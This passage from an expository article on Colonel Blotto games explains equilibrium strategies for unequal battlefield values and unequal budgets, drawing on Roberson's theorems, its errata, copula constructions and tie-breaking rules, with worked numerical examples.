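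Kovenock and Roberson set aside the case of four equal groups. But if one of those groups contains several battlefields, the player can split it in two and add the parts to two of the other groups, leaving three groups worth less than 1/2 each. The only real exception is four battlefields worth 1/4 each, for which the player can use a square.

### Why no battlefield may be worth more than half

If a battlefield is worth more than 1/2, the triangle cannot be drawn, because one side would be longer than the other two together. No other coupling works either, because the b/2 limit from the last section is 1/2 when budgets are equal.

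Both players then send everything to that battlefield, as in Gross and Wagner's solution for three battlefields, however many others there are.

When the large battlefield has exactly 1/2 of the total value, the triangle collapses into a line, but the coupling still works. The player draws X uniformly between 0 and 1, bids X on the large battlefield, and divides the remaining 1 − X among the others in proportion to their values. Battlefield i then receives 2v_i · (1 − X), which is uniform between 0 and 2v_i.

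Laslier applies the result to elections in which two parties divide a sum of money among groups of voters. Each group is a battlefield whose value is its share of the electorate. The amount a party gives a group is uniform between 0 and 2v_i, so the amount per voter is uniform between 0 and twice the average, whatever the group's size. Laslier concludes that parties treat all voters the same way when no group is a majority. If one group is a majority, both parties give it all their money in the equilibrium above.

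### One side for each battlefield

Grouping fixes the ratio between some bids. In the example, the bid on the battlefield worth 0.30 is always three times the bid on the one worth 0.10. *N-Dimensional Blotto Game with Asymmetric Battlefield Values* (Thomas, 2009) avoids this by giving every battlefield its own side in an irregular polygon whose side lengths are the battlefield values. The bids are again v_i · h_i / r.

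The proof needs a circle that touches every side. Triangles and regular polygons always have one, but most other polygons don't. Whether the values allow one comes down to a set of simple equations. From any corner of such a polygon, the distances to the nearest touching point on either side are equal. Call this distance t_k at corner k. If side k runs from corner k to corner k + 1, then

v_k = t_k + t_{k+1},

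and all the t_k must be positive. The player may place the sides in any order that makes this possible.

With five battlefields, each t_k equals 1/2 minus the combined value of two sides that don't touch. Any two such sides must therefore be worth less than 1/2 together. For the values 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, this means that 0.30 has to sit between 0.25 and 0.20, because it reaches 1/2 or more with either of them. Two of the twelve possible orders qualify:

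- 0.25, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10
- 0.25, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.15

The correlation between the bids on the battlefields worth 0.30 and 0.10 is about −0.94 under the first order and +1 in the grouped triangle.

An even number of battlefields requires a stricter condition. The odd-numbered sides together use every t_k once, and so do the even-numbered sides, so the two sets must have the same total. Values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 meet this condition because 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3 + 0.2, but values of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 don't, although grouping them into a triangle still works.

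Thomas connects these conditions to number partitioning, the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two sets whose totals are as close as possible. Here the two sets must also contain the same number of entries. For an odd number of battlefields, the totals need not match exactly, but whichever battlefield is removed, the rest must be divisible into two sets with the same number of battlefields and totals that differ by less than the removed battlefield's value. This condition is necessary but not sufficient.

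Number partitioning is hard in general, but close splits are plentiful when the list is long and the numbers are small. Thomas uses US presidential elections as an example. In 2008 the electoral votes of the 50 states and the District of Columbia ranged from 3 to 55, and all 51 can be arranged around a polygon of this kind.

### Other couplings with the same marginals

Borel's second solution for three equal battlefields uses a regular hexagon instead of the hemisphere. The hexagon consists of all allocations that put at most 2/3 on any battlefield, and its corners are the six orderings of (0, 1/3, 2/3). The player draws a point from it with density proportional to the largest deviation of any bid from 1/3. The density is therefore zero at the centre, where all bids are 1/3, and rises linearly to the same value everywhere on the edge.

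Gross and Wagner leave it to the reader to check that the marginals are uniform. Take all the allocations in which the first bid differs from 1/3 by d, and add up the density along them. The largest deviation belongs to a different bid on each of three stretches, which contribute

(1/9 − d²)/2 + d² + (1/9 − d²)/2 = 1/9.

The total does not depend on d, so every first bid between 0 and 2/3 is equally likely. By symmetry, the same is true of the other two bids.

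No equilibrium strategy for three equal battlefields uses allocations outside this hexagon. Laslier and Picard prove that with n equal battlefields, no equilibrium strategy bids more than 2/n on any battlefield. A bid of 2/n is certain to win against the polygon strategy, so a higher bid wastes resources and the whole allocation earns less than 1/2.

Sources differ on how far the hexagon solution extends. Kovenock and Roberson credit Gross and Wagner with extending both of Borel's solutions to more battlefields, but the 1950 memorandum extends only the hemisphere solution. Laslier and Picard report that the hexagon solution has a counterpart for four battlefields but not for more.

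Gross and Wagner also show that a player can leave out most of the hexagon. They replace the hexagon with six smaller ones, each a third as wide, with one in each corner, and the player rolls a die to choose among them. For any battlefield, two of the six cover the lowest third of the bid range, two the middle third and two the highest, so the marginals remain uniform. This reduces the area in use to 2/3 of the original. Repeating the step on each small hexagon produces what Gross and Wagner call "snowflakes", and after ten rounds less than 2% of the original area is left.

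Weinstein goes further with an equilibrium whose allocations form a one-dimensional set, a construction that also extends to more battlefields. A simple strategy of this kind for three battlefields starts by drawing t uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculating

(t/3, (1 + t)/3, (2 − 2t)/3).

The player then shifts the three bids around the battlefields by zero, one or two places, with equal probability. If t = 0.3, for example, the bids are 0.1, 0.433 and 0.467 before the shift. The first bid is uniform over the lower half of the range from 0 to 2/3, the second over the upper half and the third over all of it. Each battlefield receives each of the three bids a third of the time, so its marginal distribution is uniform. When t = 0, the strategy gives the shifted versions of (0, 1/3, 2/3), which made up the simple coupling in the first section. A rival could exploit the atoms of that coupling,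 but here the player also uses the allocations on the lines between those atoms.

An opponent who cares about total value has no reason to prefer facing one of these strategies over another, but their allocations can be quite different. Suppose there are 30 equal battlefields, so the average bid is 1/30. In the polygon solution, the bid farthest from the average is expected to differ from it by 78% of the average. A player could instead divide the battlefields into ten sets of three, give each set a tenth of the budget, and use the hexagon solution independently in each. The marginals would be the same, but the expected largest difference would rise to 97% of the average. In Laslier and Picard's setting, each battlefield is a voter and each bid is a share of public money, so this difference measures how unequally a party treats voters.

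The choice of equilibrium may also matter if the budgets are not quite equal. Weinstein suggests choosing among the equilibria of the equal-budget game by how robust they are when one player has a slightly larger budget.

### What changes when budgets differ

The strong player's Lotto marginals do not depend on b, so the constructions above still make its bids add up to its budget when the weak player has less. The weak player's bids are harder to construct because it must bid 0 on each battlefield with probability 1 − b.

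If there are ten equal battlefields and b = 0.5, the weak player must bid zero on five of them on average. A polygon can't produce such bids, because even a corner point has distance zero from only two sides. Grouping battlefields allows more zeros at once, but with three groups, at least one must be worth 1/3 or more. The combined bid on that group would have to reach at least 2/3, which is more than the weak player's budget.

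The triangle contains every way of dividing the budget among three battlefields, but with more battlefields, a polygon covers only a two-dimensional slice of the possible divisions. When budgets differ, Kovenock and Roberson consider it easier, "if not necessary", to work with the full set of allocations that use the whole budget, as Roberson did in 2006.

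## Roberson's solution for moderately unequal budgets

In 2006, Roberson solved the case where there are n battlefields, with n at least three, each battlefield is worth 1/n, and the weak player's budget b is above 2/n. With three battlefields, the weak player must have more than two thirds of the strong player's budget. With ten, the threshold is a fifth, and with fifty it is 4%. Paarporn and Marden credit the solution with starting a wave of applied work on cybersecurity, infrastructure protection and economic competition.

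### The theorem

In the notation used here, Theorem 2 of Roberson's paper is as follows. If 2/n < b ≤ 1, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium if and only if both players always stay within their budgets and their marginals on every battlefield are:

- The strong player bids uniformly on [0, 2/n].
- The weak player bids 0 with probability 1 − b, and otherwise uniformly on [0, 2/n].

The value of the game is b/2.

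These are the Lotto marginals for equal battlefields. The two bounds from the second section therefore prove that strategies with these marginals form an equilibrium if they satisfy the budget constraints, which is half of the theorem. It remains to show that such strategies exist and that no equilibrium has other marginals.

With five battlefields and b = 0.6, the strong player's bids range from 0 to 0.4. The weak player abandons each battlefield 40% of the time, or two of the five on average, and wins 0.3 of the total value. *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009) calls the weak player's strategy "guerilla warfare" and the strong player's "stochastic complete coverage".

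The strong player does better by covering every battlefield, because any positive bid wins where the weak player bids zero. A positive bid x of at most 0.4 wins with probability 0.4 + 1.5x, so five such bids that sum to 1 win 3.5 battlefields on average. If the strong player instead bids zero on two battlefields and 1/3 on each of the others, it wins only 3.1 on average, counting ties as half a win.

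### Marginals first, copula second

Roberson's separation of the marginals from their joint distribution, also the subject of the first chapter of the dissertation *The Colonel Blotto game with applications to the economic, military and political sciences*, relies on a theorem that Abe Sklar published in 1959. Sklar proved that every joint distribution H of n bids has the form

H(x_1, …, x_n) = C(F_1(x_1), …, F_n(x_n)),

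where F_1, …, F_n are the marginals and C is a copula. The copula is itself a joint distribution, of n numbers that are each uniform between 0 and 1. Conversely, any marginals and any copula together give a joint distribution.

The n numbers are the ranks of the bids. A bid has rank 0.7, for example, if the player bids that much or less on that battlefield 70% of the time. For the strong player, a rank of u_i corresponds to a bid of 2u_i/n, so its bids sum to 1 exactly when

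Σ u_i = n/2.

For the weak player, every rank up to 1 − b corresponds to a bid of 0, and a higher rank corresponds to a bid of (2/n) · (u_i − 1 + b)/b. Its bids sum to b exactly when

Σ max(u_i − 1 + b, 0) = nb²/2.

Each player needs a copula that only produces ranks with the right total.

Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry, in *The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game*, make the separation explicit by replacing the budget with two conditions. First, the average bids must sum to no more than the budget. Second, some joint distribution with these marginals must have a total bid that never exceeds the sum of the averages. The first condition is the Lotto budget, so the all-pay auction argument from the second section applies, and the second condition concerns only the copula.

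In *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, Roberson and Kvasov (2008) apply the auction steps to a closely related game. The steps show that the bid distributions have no atoms above zero and no gaps, and that both players have the same highest bid, which follows from the budgets.

The last step is to find the joint distributions. The strong player can use any of the equal-budget solutions from the previous section. For the weak player, Roberson's Theorem 4 shows that a suitable joint distribution exists on the budget hyperplane, the set of allocations that spend exactly b.

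### Choosing battlefields at random

The weak player's strategy is easiest to construct when k = nb is a whole number. The player

1. chooses k of the n battlefields at random, with every set of k equally likely,
2. bids 0 on the others,
3. divides the budget b among the chosen battlefields using an equal-budget solution for k battlefields.

Since b is above 2/n, k is at least 3, so the third step is always possible.

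The marginals are correct because each battlefield is chosen with probability k/n = b, and the bid on a chosen battlefield is uniform between 0 and 2/n. The average bid on a chosen battlefield is b/k = 1/n, and the maximum of a uniform bid starting at 0 is twice its average.

With n = 5 and b = 0.6, the weak player contests three battlefields, and there are ten ways to choose them. It can then use Borel's hemisphere with a triangle of height 0.6 instead of 1. The draw that gave bids of 0.08, 0.38 and 0.54 in the last section now gives 0.05, 0.23 and 0.32. If the player has chosen battlefields 2, 4 and 5, its chances against the strong player's uniform bids are:

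| Battlefield | Weak player's bid | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.575 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.800 |
| Total | 0.60 | 1.5 battlefields |

Winning 1.5 battlefields out of five is worth 0.3. Every other draw is worth the same, because the chance of winning is always 2.5 times the bid and the bids always sum to 0.6.

### Budgets in between

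If b = 0.7 and there are five battlefields, then nb = 3.5, but the weak player can't toss a coin between contesting three battlefields and contesting four. The marginals require a highest bid of 0.4 in both cases, while an equal-budget solution would give bids of up to 0.467 on three battlefields and up to 0.35 on four.

Bichler and Ghosh handle such cases by random rounding. The player starts with a probability of 0.7 of contesting each battlefield. The player then takes two battlefields at a time, raising one probability and lowering the other by the same amount until one of them reaches 0 or 1. The player chooses the direction at random, with odds that leave both probabilities unchanged on average. At the end, three battlefields have probability 1, one has probability 0, and one has probability 1/2. The player then couples three uniform bids with one bid that is zero half of the time,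 so that the four bids always sum to 0.7. Perchet and colleagues use a similar decomposition, also with at most one such mixed bid in each coupling.

When the battlefields have equal values, a simpler mixture also works. For b = 0.7 and n = 5, the player

- contests two random battlefields with probability 1/4, bidding y on one and 0.7 − y on the other, where y is uniform between 0.3 and 0.4;
- contests four random battlefields with probability 3/4, bidding u and 0.4 − u on two of them and v and 0.3 − v on the other two, where u is uniform between 0 and 0.4 and v is uniform between 0 and 0.3.

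The bids sum to 0.7 in both cases. The table gives the probability that a particular battlefield receives each kind of bid.

| Source of the bid | Between 0 and 0.3 | Between 0.3 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two battlefields contested | 0 | 0.100 |
| Four contested, pair with total 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| Four contested, pair with total 0.3 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Total | 0.525 | 0.175 |

The bids are uniform within each range, and the first range is three times as long as the second and has three times the probability, so the positive bids are uniform between 0 and 0.4. The weak player abandons the battlefield with the remaining probability, 0.3.

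With at least four battlefields, this method works for any b between 2/n and 4/n. The player contests four battlefields with probability nb/2 − 1 and two otherwise. If b is larger, the player can first set aside random pairs of battlefields, bidding u and 2/n − u on each pair, until the remaining budget is in this range.

That can leave only three battlefields, or there may be only three to begin with, so the player needs another method for this case. Suppose n = 3 and b = 0.8. The highest bid is 2/3, and the player

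- abandons one random battlefield with probability 0.6, and divides 0.8 between the other two so that each bid is uniform between 2/15 and 2/3;
- contests all three with probability 0.4, drawing t uniformly between 0 and 1 and placing the bids 2t/15, (2 + 8t)/15 and (10 − 10t)/15 in random order.

For other values of b above 2/3, the probability of abandoning a battlefield is 3 − 3b, and b − 2/3 replaces 2/15. When b = 1, the player always contests all three battlefields and bids t/3, (1 + t)/3 and (2 − 2t)/3, as in the one-dimensional strategy from the last section.

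### What is unique

All equilibria have the same payoffs and the same marginals, but Schwartz and colleagues point out that a "plethora" of joint distributions is possible. With n = 5 and b = 0.6, for example, the weak player can always contest three battlefields, or it can use the mixture above and contest two half of the time and four the other half. The average number of contested battlefields is the same in every equilibrium.

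Ruling out other marginals is harder in Blotto than in Lotto. A Lotto player can raise one bid slightly and offset the increase by bidding less on another draw, but a Blotto player who spends the whole budget has to take the resources from another battlefield on the same draw. Roberson and Kvasov explain that the 2006 proof relies on the fact that, in constant-sum games, every equilibrium gives the same payoffs and equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, meaning that any equilibrium strategy of one player is a best reply to every equilibrium strategy of the other.

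The following sketch uses these properties for n = 5 and b = 0.6. Against any equilibrium strategy of the strong player, no allocation earns the weak player more than 0.3, but the strategy of choosing three random battlefields earns 0.3 on average. Every allocation in that strategy must therefore earn exactly 0.3, apart from a set with probability zero.

Suppose the weak player contests battlefields 1, 2 and 3 with the hexagon solution, which covers every way of dividing 0.6 with no bid above 0.4. If it bids 0.2 on battlefield 1, its bid on battlefield 2 can be anything from 0 to 0.4, and battlefield 3 gets the rest. Moving a small amount from battlefield 1 to battlefield 2 leaves the payoff at 0.3, so the gain on battlefield 2 equals the loss on battlefield 1. This loss does not depend on the original bid on battlefield 2, so equal increases in that bid always add the same chance of winning.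 The chance of winning therefore rises linearly with the bid, and the strong player's bid distribution has no gaps or atoms between 0 and 0.4.

The strong player has no atom at 0 either. If it did, the weak player could earn more than 0.3 by moving a tiny amount to a battlefield it would otherwise have abandoned. Since the lines have the same slope on every battlefield and 0.6 units earn 0.3, each unit earns 1/2. A battlefield is worth 1/5, so a bid of y wins with probability 2.5y. The strong player's bids are therefore uniform between 0 and 0.4.

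Comparing the strong player's allocations in a similar way shows that the weak player's marginals are straight lines. The weak player never bids more than 0.4, because a bid of 0.4 is certain to win. Its bid distribution has no atom at 0.4, because the strong player could bid slightly more. On each battlefield, it therefore bids either zero or an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.4. The slopes are equal, so the probability of a zero bid is the same on every battlefield. The weak player must spend its whole budget, since it earns at most half of what it spends. A positive bid averages 0.2, so it must contest three of the five battlefields on average, and the probability of a zero bid is 0.4.

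In Roberson and Kvasov's game, players keep the value of whatever they don't spend. Because the payoffs no longer add up to a constant, Roberson and Kvasov could not use interchangeability and relied instead on a separating-hyperplane argument from earlier work by Kvasov. As long as the players' average spending is not too unequal, the marginals have the same form as in Roberson's theorem, but the players may hold back part of their budgets.

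Let V be the total value of the battlefields, measured in units of resource. When both players spend everything, an extra unit earns the strong player Vb/2, so it is willing to spend its whole budget only if V is at least 2/b. With n = 5 and b = 0.6, this threshold is 3.33. If V is only 2, the weak player still spends all of its 0.6, but the strong player spends just 0.775 on average. The weak player then abandons each battlefield 23% of the time instead of 40%.

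### Why the threshold is 2/n

As its budget shrinks, the weak player contests fewer battlefields but keeps the same distribution of bids on those it contests. Kovenock and Roberson explain the threshold as the point at which the weak player can't contest any fewer battlefields.

The weak player contests nb battlefields on average, which is two when b = 2/n. It can then bid y on one and b − y on the other, and both bids are uniform between 0 and 2/n if y is. If it contested only one, it would have to bid its whole budget there, which would create an atom at b that the strong player could beat with a slightly higher bid. If b is below 2/n, these marginals would have the weak player contest fewer than two battlefields on average, so it would sometimes contest only one and the atom would be unavoidable.

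The threshold can also be seen geometrically. With three battlefields, each allocation is a point in space, and the allocations with no bid above 2/3 form a cube whose edges along the axes end at 2/3. The allocations that spend exactly b lie on a plane that meets each axis at b. If b is greater than 2/3, the plane passes beyond the ends of those edges but still cuts through the cube. A player can then bid the maximum of 2/3 on one battlefield and still have b − 2/3 left for the others.

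The part of the plane inside the cube is a hexagon, whose corners are the six orderings of (0, b − 2/3, 2/3). Its shape depends on b:

- When b = 1, it is the regular hexagon from Borel's second solution.
- When b = 0.8, it has three long sides and three short ones. On a long side, the bid on one battlefield is zero. The three-battlefield strategy above puts 60% of its draws on the long sides and the other 40% on lines across the hexagon that join two of its corners.
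- When b = 2/3, the short sides have shrunk to points and the hexagon has become a triangle. The weak player stays on the edges of the triangle and always abandons exactly one battlefield.

If b is below 2/3, the triangle does not reach the far faces of the cube, so the weak player cannot make the highest bids that the marginals require.

With more battlefields, the cube becomes an n-dimensional box and the plane becomes a hyperplane, but the condition is the same. Perchet and colleagues confirm it with a result from joint mixability theory. Suppose each bid is zero with some probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and some maximum. A player can couple such bids so that they always add up to the same total if and only if no maximum exceeds that total. Here every maximum is 2/n and the total is b.

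When b = 2/n, the marginals still give an equilibrium, but the uniqueness argument fails for the strong player. The weak player always contests exactly two battlefields, so each of its positive bids determines the other, and there is no third bid to vary. In *Errata*, Roberson (2010) therefore moved this case to the theorem for smaller budgets.

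## When the weak player's budget is very small

The marginals from Roberson's solution for moderately unequal budgets include bids of up to 2/n, and the weak player cannot make the largest of these if b is smaller than 2/n. The strong player can exploit this because a bid of b is enough to stop the weak player on any battlefield. Its gain depends on how many battlefields it can cover with such bids. With five battlefields, it can cover three when b = 0.3, four when b = 0.22 and all five when b = 0.2.

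All battlefields are again worth 1/n, with n at least three unless stated otherwise. The solution changes form at b = 2/n, 1/(n − 1) and 1/n. A rule for ties also becomes necessary, so until ties are discussed below, the strong player wins any battlefield where both players bid the same amount.

### Budgets between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n

Roberson published a corrected version of Theorem 3 of the 2006 paper in 2010. If 1/(n − 1) ≤ b ≤ 2/n, strategies that stay within the budgets and have these marginals form an equilibrium:

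- The weak player bids 0 with probability 1 − 2/n, and otherwise uniformly on [0, b].
- The strong player bids exactly b with probability 2/(nb) − 1, and otherwise uniformly on [0, b]. Its density below b is 2(b − 1/n)/b².

The value of the game is 2/n − 2/(n²b).

With five battlefields and b = 0.3, the weak player bids zero on each battlefield with probability 60%. The strong player bids 0.3 with probability 1/3 and otherwise draws its bid uniformly between 0 and 0.3. The weak player's value is 0.4 − 0.267 = 0.133, compared with 0.15 in the Lotto game.

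Two linear bounds prove the equilibrium, as they did for larger budgets. Suppose the strong player uses these marginals and the weak player replies with any allocation (y_1, …, y_n). A bid of y_i wins with probability at most 2(b − 1/n) · y_i/b². This also holds for a bid of exactly b, because the strong player wins ties. Each battlefield is worth 1/n and the bids sum to at most b, so

weak player's payoff ≤ (1/n) · 2(b − 1/n)/b² · b = 2/n − 2/(n²b).

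Now suppose the weak player uses its marginals and the strong player replies with (x_1, …, x_n). A bid of x_i wins with probability at most (1 − 2/n) + (2/n) · x_i/b. Adding up over the battlefields,

strong player's payoff ≤ 1 − 2/n + 2/(n²b).

The bounds sum to 1, so neither player can gain by deviating. Roberson and Kvasov use the same linear payoffs, minus the cost of the resources, in their game where unspent resources keep their value.

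### Making the bids add up

The weak player can produce its marginals by choosing two battlefields at random and bidding y on one and b − y on the other, with y uniform between 0 and b.

The strong player's bids are easier to analyze in terms of their shortfalls, the amounts by which they fall below b. Each shortfall is 0 with probability 2/(nb) − 1 and otherwise uniform between 0 and b. If the bids sum to 1, the shortfalls sum to nb − 1. The shortfalls therefore have the same form as the weak player's bids in the previous section, and the same condition applies. The highest possible shortfall, b, must be no more than the total, nb − 1. This is equivalent to b ≥ 1/(n − 1), the lower end of the theorem's range.

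For five battlefields and b = 0.3, the shortfalls must sum to 0.5. One suitable strategy is to assign the following bids to the battlefields at random:

- With probability 1/3, bid 0.3 on three battlefields and divide the remaining 0.1 between the other two, with each bid uniform between 0 and 0.1.
- With probability 2/3, bid 0.3 on one battlefield, divide 0.3 between two others so that each bid is uniform between 0 and 0.3, and divide 0.4 between the last two so that each bid is uniform between 0.1 and 0.3.

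The bids sum to 1 in both cases. On average, 5/3 battlefields out of the five receive exactly 0.3, which gives each battlefield the required probability of 1/3.

If b is below 1/(n − 1), the marginals would sometimes have the strong player bid almost nothing on a battlefield. Even if it then bid b on each of the other n − 1 battlefields, it would use less than its budget of 1 and waste the rest. But its marginals use the whole budget on average, so it cannot waste any.

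### What the errata changed

The errata withdrew the claim that the strong player's marginals in Theorem 3 are unique. They also moved the case b = 2/n to Theorem 3, which Roberson describes as fixing a typographical error. The weak player's marginals are still unique. The payoffs are also unique, because the game is constant-sum.

The withdrawn claim that both players have unique marginals still appears in work from before 2010, such as Kovenock and Roberson's *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances* (2008), which restates the original theorem.

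An example shows why the claim fails. Suppose there are five battlefields and b = 0.25. The strong player bids 0.25 on three randomly chosen battlefields and 0.125 on the other two. The weak player cannot beat a bid of 0.25, and it cannot bid more than 0.125 on two battlefields at once. So it wins at most one battlefield, and only if it bids more than 0.125 on one of the two where the strong player bids 0.125. That happens with probability 2/5, so its payoff is at most 2/5 × 1/5 = 0.08. Theorem 3 gives the same value, although its marginals for the strong player include every bid between 0 and 0.25.

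The strategy works for any b in this range if 2/b is a whole number. The strong player bids b on 2/b − n battlefields and b/2 on the rest. When b = 2/n, it bids 1/n on every battlefield and does not need to randomise. It could announce this allocation in advance, since a weak player with a budget of 2/n can bid more than 1/n on only one battlefield.

Roberson's explanation is that the strong player's marginals no longer have to be continuous. Since the weak player bids y and b − y, only the sum of its two chances of winning matters. The strong player can keep that sum constant with a bid distribution that rises steadily or with one that jumps at b/2.

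### Why ties matter

When b is above 2/n, the strong player's bids have no atoms, so who wins ties doesn't matter. In the range of Theorem 3, the strong player often bids exactly b, and the weak player can match that bid by sending its whole budget to one battlefield.

In the earlier example with five battlefields and b = 0.3, a bid of 0.3 against the marginals in Theorem 3 beats the strong player with probability 2/3 and ties with probability 1/3. If the strong player wins ties, the bid earns 2/3 × 1/5 = 0.133. If the players split ties, the weak player also gets half the battlefield's value in a tie, which adds 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/5 = 0.033 for a total of 0.167. Under that rule, the strong player's strategy is no longer optimal.

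Roberson and Kvasov therefore let the stronger player win when both bid the weaker player's entire budget, and split all other ties equally. In the alliance paper, Kovenock and Roberson let the player with more resources win every tie, and note that a range of tie-breaking rules would give similar results. These rules are meant to let the stronger player win without bidding slightly more than b.

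When ties are split, the strong player can still get as close as it likes to the same payoff. It can act as if the weak player's budget were 0.301, which holds the weak player to 0.1342, or 0.3001, which holds it to 0.1334. But no strategy holds the weak player to exactly 0.1333. Any bid above 0.3 wastes resources against the weak player's strategy, so an optimal strategy for the strong player would never include one. The strong player can bid 0.3 on at most three of the five battlefields. If the weak player then sends its whole budget to a random battlefield, it wins outright at least 2/5 of the time and at worst ties otherwise, so it earns at least (2/5 + 3/10) × 1/5 = 0.14.

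The game with split ties therefore has no exact equilibrium for this budget. It does have an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε, which Bichler and Ghosh show for all budgets. Kovenock and Roberson were referring to this problem when they wrote that the tie rule "must be chosen judiciously" in this range.

### Budgets between 1/n and 1/(n − 1)

When b is below 1/(n − 1), the strong player can bid b on all but one battlefield and have something left for the last one. Call the remainder r:

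r = 1 − (n − 1)b.

If there are five battlefields and b = 0.22, four bids of 0.22 use 0.88 of the strong player's budget and leave r = 0.12 for the fifth. The strong player chooses at random which battlefield gets the 0.12, and the weak player can win only that one. Outbidding 0.12 on two battlefields would take more than 0.24, so the weak player can do it on only one and has to guess which. It guesses correctly with probability at most 1/5, and each battlefield is worth 1/5, so it earns at most 1/25 = 0.04.

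The weak player can also guarantee 0.04 by sending its whole budget to a random battlefield. Covering all five would require 1.1 from the strong player, more than it has, so it must bid less than 0.22 on at least one. The weak player picks such a battlefield with probability at least 1/5. The value is therefore 0.04, or 1/n² in general. This argument works as long as r is at least b/2, which means b ≤ 2/(2n − 1), or about 0.222 for five battlefields.

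With b = 0.23, the remainder is only 0.08. The weak player could bid 0.115 on two battlefields and search both for the low bid, which would double its payoff to 0.08. To prevent this, the strong player has to vary the low bid:

- The strong player bids 0.23 on three random battlefields. On the other two it bids (0.23, 0.08), (0.155, 0.155) or (0.08, 0.23), each with probability 1/3.
- The weak player chooses two random battlefields and bids (0.23, 0), (0.115, 0.115) or (0, 0.23), each with probability 1/3.

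On each battlefield, the strong player bids 0.08 with probability 2/15 and 0.155 with probability 2/15. The weak player can spend enough to beat either bid on one battlefield, or enough to beat 0.08 on two. Either way, it wins 4/15 of a battlefield on average, which is worth 4/75, or about 0.053.

As b approaches 1/(n − 1), the remainder shrinks and the players need more and more different bids. Let m be b/r, rounded up to a whole number. In Roberson's solution, as Kovenock and Roberson restate it in the alliance paper, the strong player bids b on n − 2 random battlefields. It then chooses one of m equally likely pairs of bids for the other two, taken from m evenly spaced amounts between r and b. The weak player bids 0 on n − 2 random battlefields and also has m equally likely pairs for the rest, made up of evenly spaced amounts between 0 and b. The value is

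(2m − 2)/(mn²).

This formula can be checked by counting how many of the opponent's possible bids each player can beat.

Start with the weak player's replies. The strong player's possible bids are m steps apart from r to b, with a gap of s = (b − r)/(m − 1) between neighbouring steps. Since m is at least b/r, s is no larger than r. The weak player can never beat the top step, so to beat m steps in total it would have to spread them over at least two battlefields. This costs more than

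2r + (m − 2)s ≥ r + (m − 1)s = b.

The weak player can therefore beat at most m − 1 steps. Each step below the top has probability 2/(nm) on a given battlefield, and each battlefield is worth 1/n, so it earns at most (m − 1) · 2/(n²m).

Now consider the strong player's replies. To match every possible bid of the weak player on every battlefield, it would have to spend nb, which is b − r more than its budget. The weak player's bids are b/(m − 1) apart, so the strong player saves that much each time it leaves one more of them unmatched. It must leave at least

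(b − r) · (m − 1)/b = (m − 1) − (m − 1) · r/b

unmatched. Because m is b/r rounded up, m − 1 is less than b/r and the last term is less than 1. The number of unmatched bids is whole, so it is at least m − 1. Each again has probability 2/(nm), and the weak player earns at least the same amount as before.

The value therefore rises in steps. With five battlefields, it is 0.040 for budgets above 0.2 and up to 0.222, then 0.053 up to 0.231, 0.060 up to 0.235 and 0.064 up to 0.238. Infinitely many steps occur before b = 0.25, and the value approaches 0.08, which is what Theorem 3 gives there.

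Within a step, extra resources don't increase the weak player's expected winnings. With b = 0.22, for example, the weak player could give away 0.019 without lowering them. In Kovenock and Roberson's alliance paper, players give resources to an ally fighting the same enemy for a different reason, which is that the gift can draw the enemy's forces away from the giver. Kovenock and Roberson simplify the analysis by letting the number of battlefields grow very large, which makes the ranges below 2/n disappear.

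### The two-battlefield game

These pairs of bids come from Gross and Wagner's solution to the game with two battlefields. After bidding b on n − 2 battlefields, the strong player has 1 − (n − 2)b left for the other two. In the example with b = 0.23, it has 0.31 left against the weak player's 0.23. The weak player does not know which two battlefields these are, so each of its bids has only a 2/n chance of landing on one of them.

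With two battlefields, 1/n is 1/2 and 1/(n − 1) is 1, so the finite-bid range includes every unequal budget that gives the weak player any chance of success. The bid on one battlefield determines how much is left for the other, so most marginal distributions cannot be coupled within the budget.

Gross and Wagner's solution also covers two battlefields of different value. Write c = v_2/v_1 and let m be 1/(1 − b), rounded down. Converted to the payoffs used here, the weak player's value for b below 1 is

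v_1 · (1 − 1/S), where S = 1 + c + c² + … + c^(m−1).

Suppose the battlefields are worth 0.6 and 0.4 and b = 0.6. Then m = 2 and the value is 0.24. The strong player can guard one battlefield by sending more than 0.6 there, but the weak player can win the other by sending everything to it. In equilibrium, the strong player guards the more valuable battlefield 60% of the time, and the weak player attacks it 40% of the time. The weak player earns an average of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 when the strong player guards the more valuable battlefield and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 when it guards the other.

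For equal values, the formula becomes (m − 1)/(2m), which matches Roberson's formula with n = 2. The definitions of m differ only in how they treat ties. Gross and Wagner split ties equally, so the strong player has to bid more than b to be sure of winning a battlefield, and it usually has enough resources to do so. With five battlefields and b = 0.22, it can bid 0.2225 on four of them and 0.11 on the fifth, which still holds the weak player to 0.04. At the upper end of a step, the strong player has no spare resources, so the tie rule affects the value. When b = 0.24, b/r is exactly 6, and the value is 1/15 = 0.067 if the strong player wins ties but 12/175 = 0.069 if the players split them.

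The spare resources also let the strong player choose among a continuum of bids. Roberson and Kvasov confirm that the equilibrium marginals are not unique in this range, although the payoffs are. *Waging simple wars* (2015), by Macdonell and Mastronardi, completely describes the equilibria for two battlefields.

### Budgets of 1/n or less

If b is below 1/n, the strong player can bid 1/n everywhere and win every battlefield. If b is exactly 1/n, this works only if the strong player wins ties, as Kovenock and Roberson (2010) point out in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*.

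With split ties, five battlefields and b = 0.2, if the strong player bids 0.2 on every battlefield, the weak player can bid its whole budget on one and earn half of that battlefield's value, or 0.1. The strong player does better by bidding 0.21 on four random battlefields and 0.16 on the fifth. The weak player can then win only the fifth, which it picks with probability 1/5, so the game's value to the weak player is 0.04. This value falls to 0 for any b below 0.2.

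These results depend on unspent resources being worthless. When unspent resources have value, Roberson and Kvasov find that the game never becomes trivial. If the strong player always bid b everywhere, the weak player would save its resources, and the strong player would then regret having spent so much.

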